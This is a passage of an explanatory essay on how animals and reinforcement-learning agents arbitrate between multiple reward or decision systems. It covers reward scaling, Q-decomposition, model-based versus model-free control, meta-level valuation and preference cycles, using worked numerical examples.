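| 10 | 2.990 | 0.015 | 35%, 16%, 49% |
| 100 | 2.605 | 0.000 | 20%, 16%, 63% |

In the first of these robots, the food system was in control in nearly every situation where the robot carried no food. Once the robot picked up food, the food system's W fell below zero and the nest system usually took over. W fell because the food system did better when the nest system was in control. The food system had no information about the nest, so it could never have learned to deliver food and free the robot to collect more. Together the two systems made complete foraging trips, although neither contained a plan for one.

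But the fitness score set how much food counted relative to predators, and evolution built that weighting into the sizes of the rewards. Bryson's search similarly tuned her animal's thresholds according to the number of matings.

### What happens when one reward is rescaled

Suppose a designer triples all the safety system's rewards. Its values are now 3 for left and 6 for right, so it would still go right if it controlled the body alone, exactly as before. But the sum now favours right, by 14 to 13. The largest-loss rule also now selects right, since the safety system would lose 3 by going left and the food system only 2 by going right.

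W-learning gives the same result. With the same starting point and learning rate, the safety system's W reaches 2.25 after the first visit, while the food system's can only approach 2. The strongest-bid rule still favours left, by 10 to 6, but it would also switch if the designer multiplied the safety rewards by more than five.

The animal has changed direction although the food and the danger are the same. These rules assume that a unit of reward is worth the same in every system, and separate learning doesn't ensure this. A designer can't check the scale by watching one system alone, because Humphrys shows that a system with only two possible rewards, a higher one for some good event and a lower one otherwise, learns the same policy whatever the two numbers are.

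The strongest-bid rule also requires all the systems to use the same zero point. If the designer adds 100 to both of the safety system's original values, that system bids 102 and wins. The sums become 111 and 110, so they still favour left, and the losses don't change.

The effect was large in the foraging robot. Raising only the predator reward of the best forager, from 0.5 to 0.7, cut the food it brought home from 7.220 pieces per 100 steps to 0.370, even though the predator system's own policy should have been the same at both settings. The pattern across settings was irregular, though. With the food reward at 0.5 and the predator reward at 0.7, the robot still brought home 6.670 pieces. This may be partly because the winner of a situation in W-learning can depend on which system happened to lose there early on. A designer could hardly have predicted the right rewards without trying them.

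An obvious remedy is to standardise the bids. Humphrys considers a rule in which each system bids how many standard deviations its best action is above the average of its actions. Rescaling a system's rewards doesn't change this number, but the rule also discards most of the information about what is at stake. If a system has two actions of different value, the better one is always one standard deviation above the average, so the food and safety systems would both bid 1, whether the danger was a thorn bush or a leopard.

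Simpkins and Isbell wanted programmers to be able to combine systems written by different people, who might have used different scales. When they multiplied the safety system's reward by 10 in their rabbit world, an agent that summed values performed worse. Their alternative, Arbi-Q, has a switch like the one in Humphrys's house robot. The switch learns from its own reward which system to follow in each situation. It never uses the systems' values, so their scales can't distort its choices, and Arbi-Q's performance didn't fall after the same change.

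The switch's reward now sets the exchange rate between food and safety. It was 1 for finding food, 0.5 for surviving a step without food and 0 for meeting the wolf. Simpkins and Isbell scored the agents by the same formula, so the switch, unlike the summing agent, had been trained directly on the measure of success. Even so, Arbi-Q only scored about as well as the summing agent did when the systems' reward scales matched. Its advantage is that it also works when the scales don't match. Simpkins and Isbell also cite an argument, based on Arrow's theorem about voting, that no rule for combining the systems' preferences can both ignore their scales and satisfy several other reasonable conditions.

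### When summing is optimal

The scales do match if a designer defines the creature's overall reward as the sum of the systems' rewards. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars studied this case in 2003 under the name Q-decomposition. A central selector adds up the systems' values for each action and picks the action with the highest total. Simpkins and Isbell explain that this converges to the best overall policy if the systems learn by a method called Sarsa, but that Q-learning can bias it away from that policy.

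The two methods differ in how they value the next situation:

- Q-learning moves the old estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, b), which uses the best next action for that system.
- Sarsa moves it towards r + γ Q(s′, a′), where *a′* is the action that the creature actually takes next.

Under Sarsa, all the systems estimate the value of the same future. If that future contains food worth 6 and water worth 6, their estimates add up to the true total of 12. Under Q-learning, each system estimates the value of a future in which it controls the body from the next step onwards. These futures can't all happen, so the sum of the estimates can be too high.

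Suppose an animal can stay where it is and get food worth 6 and water worth 6, or walk to a fork in the path where it can reach food worth 10 or water worth 10, but not both. The walk carries no penalty, and later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

| | Stay | Walk to the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Food system's value under Q-learning | 6 | 10 |
| Water system's value under Q-learning | 6 | 10 |
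| Sum | 12 | 20 |
| What the animal actually gets | 12 | 10 |

The animal walks to the fork and gets 10 when it could have had 12. More experience doesn't help. Even if the animal turns towards the food every time, the water system's value for the fork stays at 10, because water was available there. With Sarsa, that value would fall to 0, the sum would fall to 10, and the animal would stay.

This error could be dangerous as well as wasteful. A safety system that learns by Q-learning penalizes walking up to a sleeping predator only slightly, because it estimates the danger as if the animal will run away on the next step. If the food system wins control again on that step, the animal doesn't run.

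Q-decomposition is optimal only relative to the summed reward, so the designer has to choose a common scale before the systems start learning. It is in effect a common-currency architecture that divides the work of estimating value among several learners. It also suits only goals that a sum can express. For example, an animal that dies when either its food or its water runs out can't make up for a lack of water by eating more, and a sum of separate food and water rewards wouldn't capture this.

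### One learner against several

More recent work has tested whether an agent learns better with separate systems even when a combined reward is available. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) studied agents that had to keep four internal levels, comparable to hydration or blood sugar, near a target of 5. Each level started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 on every step. Four resources, one for each need, lay at the corners of a square grid. Each agent started in the middle and could see only the squares around it. If it stayed at one corner, it restored one level while the other three kept falling. It had a single life of 30,000 steps to learn in.

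One agent used a single neural network to learn Q-values from a combined reward. The other had four networks, each with a reward for one need, and chose the action with the highest summed Q-value. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. Dulberg and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.5 for both agents. That value suited the single-network agent best, so the choice didn't put it at a disadvantage.

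In their first experiment, Dulberg and colleagues varied how long the agents acted at random early on, which is how Q-learners normally explore. The single learner improved as this period lengthened, up to 10,000 steps. With almost no random period, the modular agent did at least as well as the best single learners. The systems explore for one another, because when the water system prevails and the body moves to the water, the food system learns about a place it would never have chosen.

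The second experiment tested adaptation. Halfway through each agent's life, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one level at 20, far above anything the agent had encountered, where its actions couldn't change it. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single learner's control of them worsened and didn't clearly recover.

The second result may be partly due to the reward formulas. Each agent was rewarded for reducing its "drive", which depends on the distance *d* of each level from its target. In the published settings, a separate system's drive is *d*², while the single learner's is √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴), which isn't the sum of the separate drives. A level fixed at 20 is 15 away from its target. If another level moves from 2 away to 1 away, and the remaining two are on target, the separate system for that level receives 2² − 1² = 3. The single learner receives √(15⁴ +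 2⁴) − √(15⁴ + 1⁴), or about 0.03. If the simulation applied the formula as printed, the single learner had almost no reward left to relearn from, and a combined reward that added the squares might have narrowed the gap. This problem doesn't affect the exploration result, because no level was stuck.

The modular agent also did well even though it combined Q-learning with summing, which can lead to overestimates. The low discount factor probably helped. At γ = 0.5, a reward five steps away counts for only 1/32 of its full value, so mistakes about which module will control the body later have little effect. A task that required longer planning would be a harder test of the design.

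The same group extended the comparison to a variety of environments in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The modular agents again explored without imposed randomness, coped well when the environment changed, and still kept their levels balanced as the number of needs grew. The group attributed the last two advantages to the built-in exploration and to a more efficient representation of the problem. It suggested that the same principles might explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves". The hypothesis is reasonable, but such simulations can show only that this design would be useful, not that human minds have it.

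The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the modular agent as an extension of earlier models in which a single learner regulates all the body's needs. Mahajan's Oxford thesis, *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (2025), combines several value functions so that an agent can explore cautiously, and finds a trade-off between safety and efficiency. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) addresses arbitration among several value learners in an agent that must adapt to new tasks without forgetting old ones. Those learners use different methods but serve the same need, so they should have less trouble with mismatched scales.

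In 2022, Dulberg and colleagues avoided mismatched scales by giving all four needs the same target, starting level and drive formula. If they had recorded water in units a tenth the size, every distance from the water target would have been ten times larger, and the water system's rewards would have been a hundred times larger because the formula squares the distance. Water would then have dominated both the modular agent's sum and the single learner's combined reward, so this problem isn't specific to the modular design. The experiment tested separate systems only in the learning phase, when an agent forms its tendencies, because in the decision phase the modular agent chose by adding up values on a common scale. Dulberg and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with another learner that adjusts the weight of each need as circumstances change. Like the switch in Arbi-Q, that learner would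 need its own reward.

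## Choosing which decision system to follow

The switches in Arbi-Q and in Humphrys's house robot chose among systems that had different jobs but learned in the same way. People and other animals also seem to have decision systems that serve the same needs by different methods. A thirsty animal may have both a habit of going to the pool and a memory of the terrain that it can use to plan. When the habit and the plan would lead to different actions, some process has to determine which one the animal follows.

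### Habits, plans and reflexes

*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes two of these methods. A model-free system, such as a Q-learner, looks up a stored value for each action. This is quick, but when the world changes, the value stays wrong until the animal relearns it. A model-based system stores facts about the world, such as where each path leads, and calculates the values of actions when it needs them, which takes time and effort. If a fallen tree blocks one path, the system updates that one fact, and all its later calculations reflect the change.

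Suppose the thirsty animal has made so many trips to the pool that its stored value for setting out has reached 8, compared with 3 for the bushes. From a ridge it sees that the pool has dried up. A model-based system removes the water from its calculation, gets −4 for the trip, and favours the bushes at once. Seeing the dry pool does not change the value stored by a model-free system. With the same learning rate as before, the animal would make three wasted trips before that value fell below 3.

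In Pavlovian control, a third method, an animal learns that a cue predicts something good or bad, and the cue then triggers a reflexive response, such as approaching or freezing, whether or not the response helps. An animal that has learned to link an alarm call with predators may freeze when it hears the call, even where running would be safer. *Action versus valence in decision making* (2014) reports that people learn the right response less well when it conflicts with a Pavlovian one.

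Experiments with rats can separate habits from plans. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes a typical design, in which a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then go to a food tray for a pellet. The experimenter makes the pellets less attractive, for example by pairing them with illness, and then tests whether the rat still presses the lever. No pellets arrive during the test, so the rat can't learn anything new about them. After moderate training, rats press much less, which suggests that they take the pellet's current value into account. After extensive training, they keep pressing, as a model-free system would. But rats that have learned two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to the change even after extensive training.

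It's less clear that these behaviours match the algorithms exactly. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues call the usual pairing of habits with model-free learning tenuous, and Collins and Cockburn warn that overconfident use of the two categories can distort the questions researchers ask. A rat that keeps pressing a lever might be following a stored value, or it might just be repeating what it has done most often. In the second case, the habit involves no stored value that another system could compare with its own.

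### When the outputs don't match

Sripada gives an example in which the outputs of two decision systems can't be compared. A model-based system calculates that option A is worth 12 and option B is worth 4. A second system, which learned by a policy-gradient method and so stores tendencies to act instead of values, only recommends B. The agent can't choose by taking the highest value, because the recommendation isn't a number on the first system's scale and doesn't show whether B is better than A by 1 or by 100.

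Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, raised a similar example as an objection to the common-currency view. Redish, Schultheiss and Carter, in *The Computational Complexity of Valuation and Motivational Forces in Decision-Making Processes*, describe the same difficulty in laboratory experiments, where different ways of measuring what an animal values produce incompatible rankings. They suggest that each way of measuring draws on a different decision system. In their view, how several systems produce one action is among the most important open questions.

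Some pairs of systems don't have this problem. Model-based and model-free systems both estimate future reward, so their estimates are at least in the same unit and give the options a common scale. Researchers have mostly studied arbitration with this pair.

### Relying on the more certain estimate

Daw and colleagues proposed that each decision system tracks how uncertain it is about the value of each action. For each action separately, the brain uses the value from the more certain system. The animal then chooses each action with a probability proportional to that value.

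In this model an action's value is the probability that it will eventually lead to a reward. The following numbers are invented:

| | Model-based value | Model-free value | More certain system | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 0.8 | 0.4 | Model-free | 0.4 |
| Bushes | 0.6 | 0.3 | Model-based | 0.6 |

The animal goes to the bushes 60 per cent of the time, even though both systems give the pool a higher value. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since each value in the last column is the more reliable estimate for that option. The rule chooses between the systems' values separately for each option, so it doesn't have to select one system for the whole decision.

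The two systems' value estimates are uncertain for different reasons. A model-based system can use a single experience to revise the value of every action that leads to the same place, so it learns a lot from little experience. But it usually can't follow every possible path to the end, and the resulting errors grow with each step it looks ahead. A model-free system avoids these errors because it looks up stored values, but the effects of new experience spread slowly through those values, as they did from the pool back to the edge of the clearing.

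This explains much of the rats' behaviour. Early in training, the model-based system's estimates are more certain. After long training, the model-free system's estimates become more certain for the lever press, which is two steps from the food, because that system doesn't have to search. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, and the model-based system's estimates remain more certain. The model also predicts that going to the tray, which is one step from the food, will stay under model-based control. Some evidence supports this, though Daw and colleagues describe it as less persuasive. Their simulations reproduce the pattern of the results but not their exact sizes.

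Here the animal chooses which system to follow based on certainty, without estimating what each system is worth to it. It still needs a common scale for the options, because it compares a value from one system with a value from the other.

### Paying for a better decision

A rule based only on certainty ignores the effort of planning. An animal shouldn't spend a minute working out the best route to a mouthful of food. Kool and colleagues propose that people plan when the extra reward from planning is greater than its cost:

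plan if (average reward from planning − average reward from habit) > cost of planning

Earlier experiments had shown that people avoid mentally demanding tasks when they have a choice, but accept them for enough money. In 2013 Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen generalised this idea as the *expected value of control*, the reward a person can expect from exerting mental control minus the cost of exerting it. This cost includes time and the loss of attention for other tasks. According to their theory, the brain calculates this value for each action it could take and chooses the action with the highest value.

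Suppose that planning earns 0.6 points per choice, habit earns 0.5, and a person would give up 0.2 points to avoid the effort of planning. The advantage of 0.1 is too small to justify that effort. If all the rewards are five times as large, the advantage rises to 0.5 and the person should plan. But if planning and habit earn the same, the advantage stays at zero however large the rewards are, and the person should rely on habit. A simple rule of trying harder when rewards are larger would make the person plan in both cases.

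Testing this difference required one task in which planning earns more reward than habit and another in which it doesn't. In the standard task for telling planning from habit, which Daw and others introduced in 2011, planning turned out to earn no more than habit. A participant chooses between two spaceships. Each flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet the rest of the time. On the planet, the participant chooses between two aliens. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent.

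Rare flights help distinguish the two systems. If a ship flies to the planet it rarely visits and the participant finds treasure there, a model-free system favours the same ship again, because choosing it led to a reward. A model-based system favours the other ship, because that ship usually flies to the planet where the treasure was. People's choices show a mixture of the two patterns, and researchers estimate the balance by fitting a model that takes a weighted sum of the two systems' values.

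*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) examined whether more planning brings more reward. It did not in 1,000 simulations of the standard task. Among 197 participants, the correlation between planning and reward was 0.10, which was not statistically significant. The first choice matters fairly little in this task, and an all-or-nothing reward gives a planner little information about the changing chances of reward.

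They therefore designed a task in which planning earns more reward. Each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships, and in each pair one ship always flies to the first planet and the other to the second. Each planet gives a number of points that drifts over time. If the first planet gives many points on a trial with one pair, a model-based system uses that result when choosing from either pair, whereas a model-free system uses it only for the pair that the participant has just seen. Among 184 participants, the correlation between planning and reward was 0.55. People also planned more than in the standard task without being told to, but this could have been a reaction to some other feature, such as the possibility of losing points.

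Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) varied the stakes in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*. At the start of each trial, a cue showed whether the rewards would be normal or five times as large.

| | Standard task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ships at the start | 1 | 2 |
| Ship reaches its usual planet | 70% of flights | Every flight |
| Correlation of planning with reward | 0.10 | 0.55 |
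| Effect of fivefold stakes | No detectable change | More planning |

The cost-benefit account predicts this pattern. The result counts against the simple rule and also against arbitration by certainty alone, since multiplying the rewards by five doesn't make either system's predictions more accurate. People might still be using a more complicated rule of thumb, such as planning harder for high stakes whenever actions have predictable results. The experiment can't rule this out because the two tasks differ both in how predictable the results are and in whether planning earns more reward. An experiment that kept the flights equally predictable in both tasks and changed only the benefit of planning would be a stronger test.

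Planning seems to have a drawback even when people have the mental capacity for it. In an experiment by Otto and others, people who had to keep numbers in mind during some trials showed almost no sign of planning on those trials. But if capacity were the only limit, people in the new task should have planned as much for small rewards as for large ones, and they planned less for small rewards.

### Choosing a shortcut

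People also use heuristics, shortcuts that ignore some of the available information. With the *priority heuristic*, they compare options on the most important attribute first and stop if the difference exceeds a threshold. Suppose a woman is choosing between a flat that costs £900 a month and is ninety minutes from her work, and one that costs £1,050 and is ten minutes away. If rent matters most to her and her threshold is £100, she takes the cheaper flat without considering the journey. If the nearer flat cost £950, the difference in rent would be too small, and she would compare the journeys.

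Another heuristic, *elimination by aspects*, works through a list of requirements. She might rule out every flat that doesn't allow dogs, then every flat without a lift, and continue until one is left.

Hayden and Niv treat such heuristics as proof that people can choose between dissimilar goods without calculating values. Sripada agrees that people need not calculate values at the moment of choice. The priority heuristic uses magnitudes, since the woman has to judge whether £150 is a large enough difference, but she never combines rent and travel into one value per flat. Among other drawbacks, using a threshold can produce cycles of preference, but Sripada cites many studies in which simple heuristics do nearly as well as much more complex methods.

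His reply concerns an earlier step, when she chooses a heuristic. People change their methods to suit the problem. When one or two attributes matter far more than the rest, they tend to look only at those, and when many attributes matter, they weigh more of them.

Lieder and Griffiths propose that people learn which strategy to use. Each strategy has a *value of computation*, which is the benefit of the decisions it leads to minus the value of the time it takes. A person predicts this value from features of the problem, uses a strategy, and then corrects the prediction based on how well the choice turned out and how long the strategy took.

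Suppose that a full comparison of the flats would lead to a choice worth 10 on average but take time worth 6, while comparing only rents would lead to a choice worth 8 and take time worth 1. The values of computation are 4 and 7, so she should compare rents. In a city where rents are all similar, comparing them might lead to a choice worth only 3. The value of computation for comparing rents would then fall to 2, and she should make the full comparison.

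Lieder and Griffiths tested four predictions of this model against three simpler models, such as one based on learned associations, and Sripada reports that the results supported their model. This is good evidence that people can learn which strategy to use from how well each one works and how much time and effort it takes. But it doesn't show that people come to use every heuristic this way. A person could copy a good one from a friend, or natural selection could supply it, just as it can lead birds to lay the right number of eggs.

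### Valuing the systems that make recommendations

Sripada bases his main reply to the problem of mismatched outputs on these results. He describes *meta-level* valuation, in which the agent values the systems or strategies that recommend options, alongside *options-level* valuation, in which it values the options themselves. The agent can rate each system by its past accuracy, speed and required effort, and follow the one with the highest expected value.

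In his example, one system valued A at 12 and B at 4, and the other only recommended B. Suppose that following the first system has brought an average reward of 7 and following the second has brought 6, and that the agent subtracts 2 for using the first and 0.5 for using the second. The first system is then worth 5 and the second 5.5, so the agent follows the second and does B. The agent has compared the two systems on a single scale without having to turn the recommendation of B into a value comparable with the 12 and the 4.

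*Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis*, a recent perspective article, argues instead that a single common currency is unlikely to determine which decision system is followed, although some systems may contain a currency of their own and others probably don't fit the idea at all.

This disagreement is partly about definitions. The perspective article defines the common-currency hypothesis as the claim that a centralised representation in the brain combines the attributes of a choice into one measure. Sripada's ratings combine the attributes of a system, such as speed and accuracy, so they wouldn't count as a common currency under that definition even if they existed. But the disagreement is also factual, because Sripada's view implies that one scale covers systems that work in very different ways, which the perspective article describes as improbable.

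The meta-level version departs substantially from the original architecture. In Sripada's example, A and B compete without having values on a common scale. So, at least for conflicts of this kind, his defence gives up the strong claim that competition requires such values, a claim Spurrett rejected in 2009. It also gives up some of the benefits of a common currency, which was supposed to make choices sensitive to how much is at stake. Ratings based on past averages don't do this unless the agent also adjusts them for the current stakes. Without that adjustment, if the first system valued A at 1,200 instead of 12, the ratings would stay at 5 and 5.5, and the agent would still do B.

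An agent that values the recommenders instead of the options still needs a common scale. To find that one system has brought an average of 7 and another 6, the agent has to score all the results on one scale, even if one system mostly led to water and the other to food. The switch in Arbi-Q had the same requirement, since it learned from a single reward. In both cases, the scale applies to the results of past choices rather than to the current options.

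Timing is also a problem. Sripada distinguishes several ways meta-level valuation might work. In one, the agent picks a system first and runs only that system. In another, all the systems produce recommendations and the agent then picks one to follow. The agent can save effort only in the first case. If both systems have already finished, their effort, 2 and 0.5, has been used whatever the agent does, so it should compare 7 with 6 and do A. But Sripada's example of mismatched outputs seems to require both systems to have finished. Cost-benefit arbitration mostly explains how an agent avoids such conflicts, and only a rating of accuracy can resolve one that has already happened.

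### Whether the choice of system starts a regress

Choosing between decision systems may itself require a decision, which may require another, and so on, a problem that Kool and colleagues take seriously. In some models of arbitration, the agent estimates how much a round of planning would improve its choice and compares this with the effort planning takes. Making the estimate also takes effort, so an agent that did it every time could spend more effort deciding whether to plan than it saved.

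Their solution is to make the last step require little computation. A model-free process stores a "controller value" for each system, based on the rewards the system has brought and the effort it has required, and the agent looks this value up. The regress stops there because the lookup is automatic, like a reflex, so the agent doesn't have to choose it.

Choosing between systems by their stored values works, but like a habit, the choice adapts slowly. If the world changes so that planning suddenly becomes worthwhile, the stored values will take a while to reflect the change. In the stakes experiment, people also adjusted their planning from one trial to the next. A single stored value per system couldn't produce that, so they would have needed to store a separate value for each level of stakes or multiply a stored value by the cued amount. Either would still take much less computation than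 planning.

### What would count against the meta-level claim

Sripada accepts that the evidence for meta-level valuation isn't decisive. He says the common-currency view as a whole would be false if researchers disproved all or most of the specific mechanisms it relies on, such as cost-benefit arbitration and learned strategy selection. That standard is generous, since several of these mechanisms could be disproved without making the view false. A defender could also respond to each failure at one level by proposing a common currency at another. The view is easier to test for one kind of conflict at a time.

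The stakes experiment was a test of this sort. If people had planned more for large rewards in both tasks, the simple rule would have explained their choices better. A more demanding test would vary accuracy, delay and effort separately. If people rate systems on one scale, a large enough gain in accuracy should make up for a longer delay or more effort. If they will accept up to two more seconds of waiting, or up to a certain amount of effort, for 10 extra points, they should also be roughly indifferent between that wait and that effort. If they always followed the most accurate system, however slow, or switched systems whenever the last choice had gone badly, they would be using a fixed rule, and the meta-level claim would be wrong for those choices.

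### Blending the systems or training them together

An agent may not need to choose between systems if it can add up their values. Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, combine all three kinds of control in this way. In outline, each action receives a score:

score = *p* × model-based value + (1 − *p*) × model-free value + Pavlovian term

The weight *p* rises when the model-based system has been predicting well. The agent then picks an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked.

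In the example of the dry pool, the model-based value of the trip was −4 and the stored value was 8. Both systems can value the bushes at 3. With *p* at 0.7, the trip scores 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 8 = −0.4, so the animal will probably go to the bushes. If *p* were below about 0.42, the trip would score higher than the bushes. A Pavlovian attraction to the green reeds around the pool could also make the trip score higher. If it added 4, the trip would score 3.6 even with *p* at 0.7.

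The Pavlovian term affects the choice only if it differs between actions. If the reeds added 4 to the score of every action, the probabilities wouldn't change, because this method of choosing depends only on the differences between scores.

Guidi and colleagues tested the design on four simulated agents that had to locate a radio beacon on a grid of 24 by 36 cells. Gates with a clear line to the beacon gave a Pavlovian reward of 5, and areas without satellite positioning gave −5. Over 60 runs, agents with the Pavlovian term learned the task much earlier than agents that learned only from the results of their actions. Agents that also planned did best. But the cues in this world were reliable, since the gates did help. The test therefore gives little indication of how the design would cope with misleading cues, and Pavlovian responses cause trouble for people when cues mislead them.

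Blending is nearly the same as options-level valuation. It works because the designers put all three terms in the same unit, and it is as sensitive to the scale of each term as a sum of separate food and safety values is. It can't include a recommendation to do B that has no value attached, unless the designer converts it into a bonus of some chosen size.

Some of the evidence for meta-level valuation also uses a weighted sum. Kool and colleagues measured planning as the weight on model-based values in a blend. In their model of a participant, costs and benefits set this weight, and the blended values of the options determine the choice. Their results therefore support the view that people value systems as well as options. They aren't evidence that people can value systems without valuing options, which Sripada's example of mismatched outputs requires.

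Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, do without a separate arbiter. Their agent has two neural networks, a simple one that proposes an action and a more capable one that can override it. Training adjusts both to maximise a single quantity:

expected reward − λ × (complexity of the simple network + size of the overrides)

The number λ (lambda) sets how much reward the agent should give up to keep its behaviour simple. Because overriding the simple network is penalised, that network learns to handle whatever the agent does most often, and the capable network intervenes when the usual action would be wrong. In a navigation task with one common goal and one rare goal, the intact agent reached both. When the researchers disabled the capable network, the agent ignored its instructions and always went to the common goal, much as people with damage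 to the front of the brain sometimes go to a familiar place instead of the one they intended. Given a choice between two sets of problems, the agent also preferred the set that needed fewer overrides, as people do.

This agent does not estimate the value of either network when it acts. Instead, λ set the trade-off between reward and effort during training, and this trade-off shaped the networks. If such an agent were trained with a cue for high stakes, it could probably learn to override its habits more often when doing so would bring five times the reward, and to follow them when overriding them would bring nothing, which is the pattern in the stakes experiments. People could therefore be sensitive to the effort and benefits of planning either because they store values for their own decision systems or because past effort and benefits have shaped their tendencies.

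## What each architecture implies for consistent choice

Suppose an animal leaves some bushes for a stream, the stream for a pool, and the pool for the bushes, although neither its needs nor the three places have changed. Each move might look sensible, but the animal is back where it started and has wasted energy. Whether it can end up moving in a circle like this depends on how it settles conflicts between its needs.

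### Cycles, gaps and money pumps

Preferences are transitive if an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. They are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The animal above prefers one place to the other in every pair, so its preferences are complete, but they form a cycle, so they aren't transitive.

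An agent can have incomplete preferences even if it always ends up picking something. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, explains this by contrasting indifference with what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when the egg comes with a dollar.

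The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. She has juice. She pays a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and another to swap the tea for juice. She now has what she started with and is three pennies poorer.

If she knew about all three offers in advance, she might stop at coffee, because accepting tea would lead back to juice. But foresight doesn't always prevent a loss. Suppose a café offers her tea for a penny. If she declines, she can have free coffee, and if she declines that too, she can choose between free juice and free tea. She knows that she would choose juice over tea at the end, so she would take the coffee. So her first choice is effectively between tea for a penny and free coffee, and she likes tea enough to pay for it, even though she could have had it free by declining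 the first two offers.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses this stricter standard, which assumes that the agent knows the whole decision problem in advance. He thinks there are compelling arguments of this kind for both transitivity and completeness.

### What a fixed scale guarantees

An agent that gives every option a fixed number and picks the highest can't have cyclical preferences. If the pool's number is at least as high as the stream's, and the stream's is at least as high as the bushes', then the pool's is at least as high as the bushes'. Its preferences are also complete, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Adding a fourth place doesn't affect the choice between the pool and the bushes, because it doesn't change their numbers.

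The guarantee holds only while the numbers stay fixed. An animal that drinks its fill and then prefers the bushes isn't choosing in a cycle, because its needs have changed. But cycles could return if an option's value depended on what the agent compared it with. People seem to judge outcomes against a hidden reference point, and Glimcher (2022) notes that shifting it systematically can produce cycles of choice. An agent with a common currency can therefore still choose inconsistently.

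An agent can also choose consistently without an internal common currency. If there are finitely many options, anyone can turn a complete and transitive ranking into numbers by scoring each option by how many others it beats. A set of task systems that happens to produce such a ranking therefore has an ultimate currency.

### Voting and the largest loss

Task systems that are each perfectly consistent can combine into an inconsistent animal. Suppose three systems rank three places, and the animal goes wherever a majority of them prefer:

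| System | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | A | B | C |
| Water | B | C | A |
| Safety | C | A | B |

The food and safety systems rank A above B, the food and water systems rank B above C, and the water and safety systems rank C above A. Patty and Penn (2015), in *Debates Surrounding Social Choice*, call this a Condorcet cycle. There is no Condorcet winner, meaning an option that a majority prefers to every other.

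The result then depends on the order of comparison, because the animal goes to whichever place it considers last. If it compares A with B and then compares the winner with C, it goes to C. If it starts with B and C, it goes to A. If it starts with C and A, it goes to B.

Such cycles may be rare. Three systems can rank three places in 216 combinations, and only 12 of them produce a cycle. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting avoids cycles when the options lie along a line and each system ranks an option lower the further it is from that system's top choice. For example, the safety system might rank staying under cover first, the food system a spot 10 metres into the clearing, and the water system the pool 30 metres out. A majority of the systems then ranks 10 metres above any other distance.

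Using magnitudes instead of votes doesn't always prevent cycles. Under the largest-loss rule from modular reinforcement learning, the system that would lose most by not getting its way decides. Suppose the three systems have learned these values:

| System | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Water | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Safety | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Sum | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Between A and B, the food system would lose 3 at B, while the other two would each lose 1.5 at A, so the animal goes to A. Between B and C, the water system would lose 3 at C, so the animal goes to B. Between C and A, the safety system would lose 3 at A, so the animal goes to C. Each choice avoids the largest single loss, but together the choices form a cycle. A majority vote on the same numbers also produces a cycle, in the opposite direction. Adding up the values avoids both cycles because it gives each place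 a single total, and here the three totals are equal.

### Priority, thresholds and vetoes

Strict priority is cruder than voting, but its choices are transitive, even those of the fixed-priority animal that dies of thirst beside the pool. Suppose safety comes first, and water matters only between equally safe places. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A is at least as safe as B, and B is at least as safe as C. If the three differ at all in safety, A is safer than C and ranks above it. If they are equally safe, A has more water than B and B has more than C, so A again ranks above C.

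If safety has strict priority over water and both vary continuously, no function can reproduce the ranking by giving each option a real number. At each level of safety, an option with one unit of water must have a higher number than an option with no water, so there is an interval between the two numbers. The interval for any higher level of safety must lie entirely above that one, so the intervals don't overlap. Every interval contains at least one fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), so each level of safety would have its own fraction. This is impossible because a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions.

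An animal with coarse senses avoids the problem. If it can distinguish only whole-number levels of safety and ten levels of water, from 0 to 9, then 10 × safety + water exactly reproduces strict priority for safety. An observer could therefore describe this animal as having a common scale of value, on which one level of safety is worth ten levels of water.

Thresholds can make priority inconsistent. Suppose the animal goes to the safer of two places if they differ in safety by more than 1.5, and otherwise to the one with more water:

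| Place | Safety | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Bushes | 3 | 1 |
| Stream | 2 | 2 |
| Pool | 1 | 3 |

The stream beats the bushes because it has more water and they differ in safety by only 1. The pool beats the stream for the same reason. But the bushes beat the pool because the bushes are safer by 2. This is the cycle in which the animal walked from the bushes to the stream, to the pool, and back to the bushes. The priority heuristic for choosing a flat has the same structure, with rent in place of safety.

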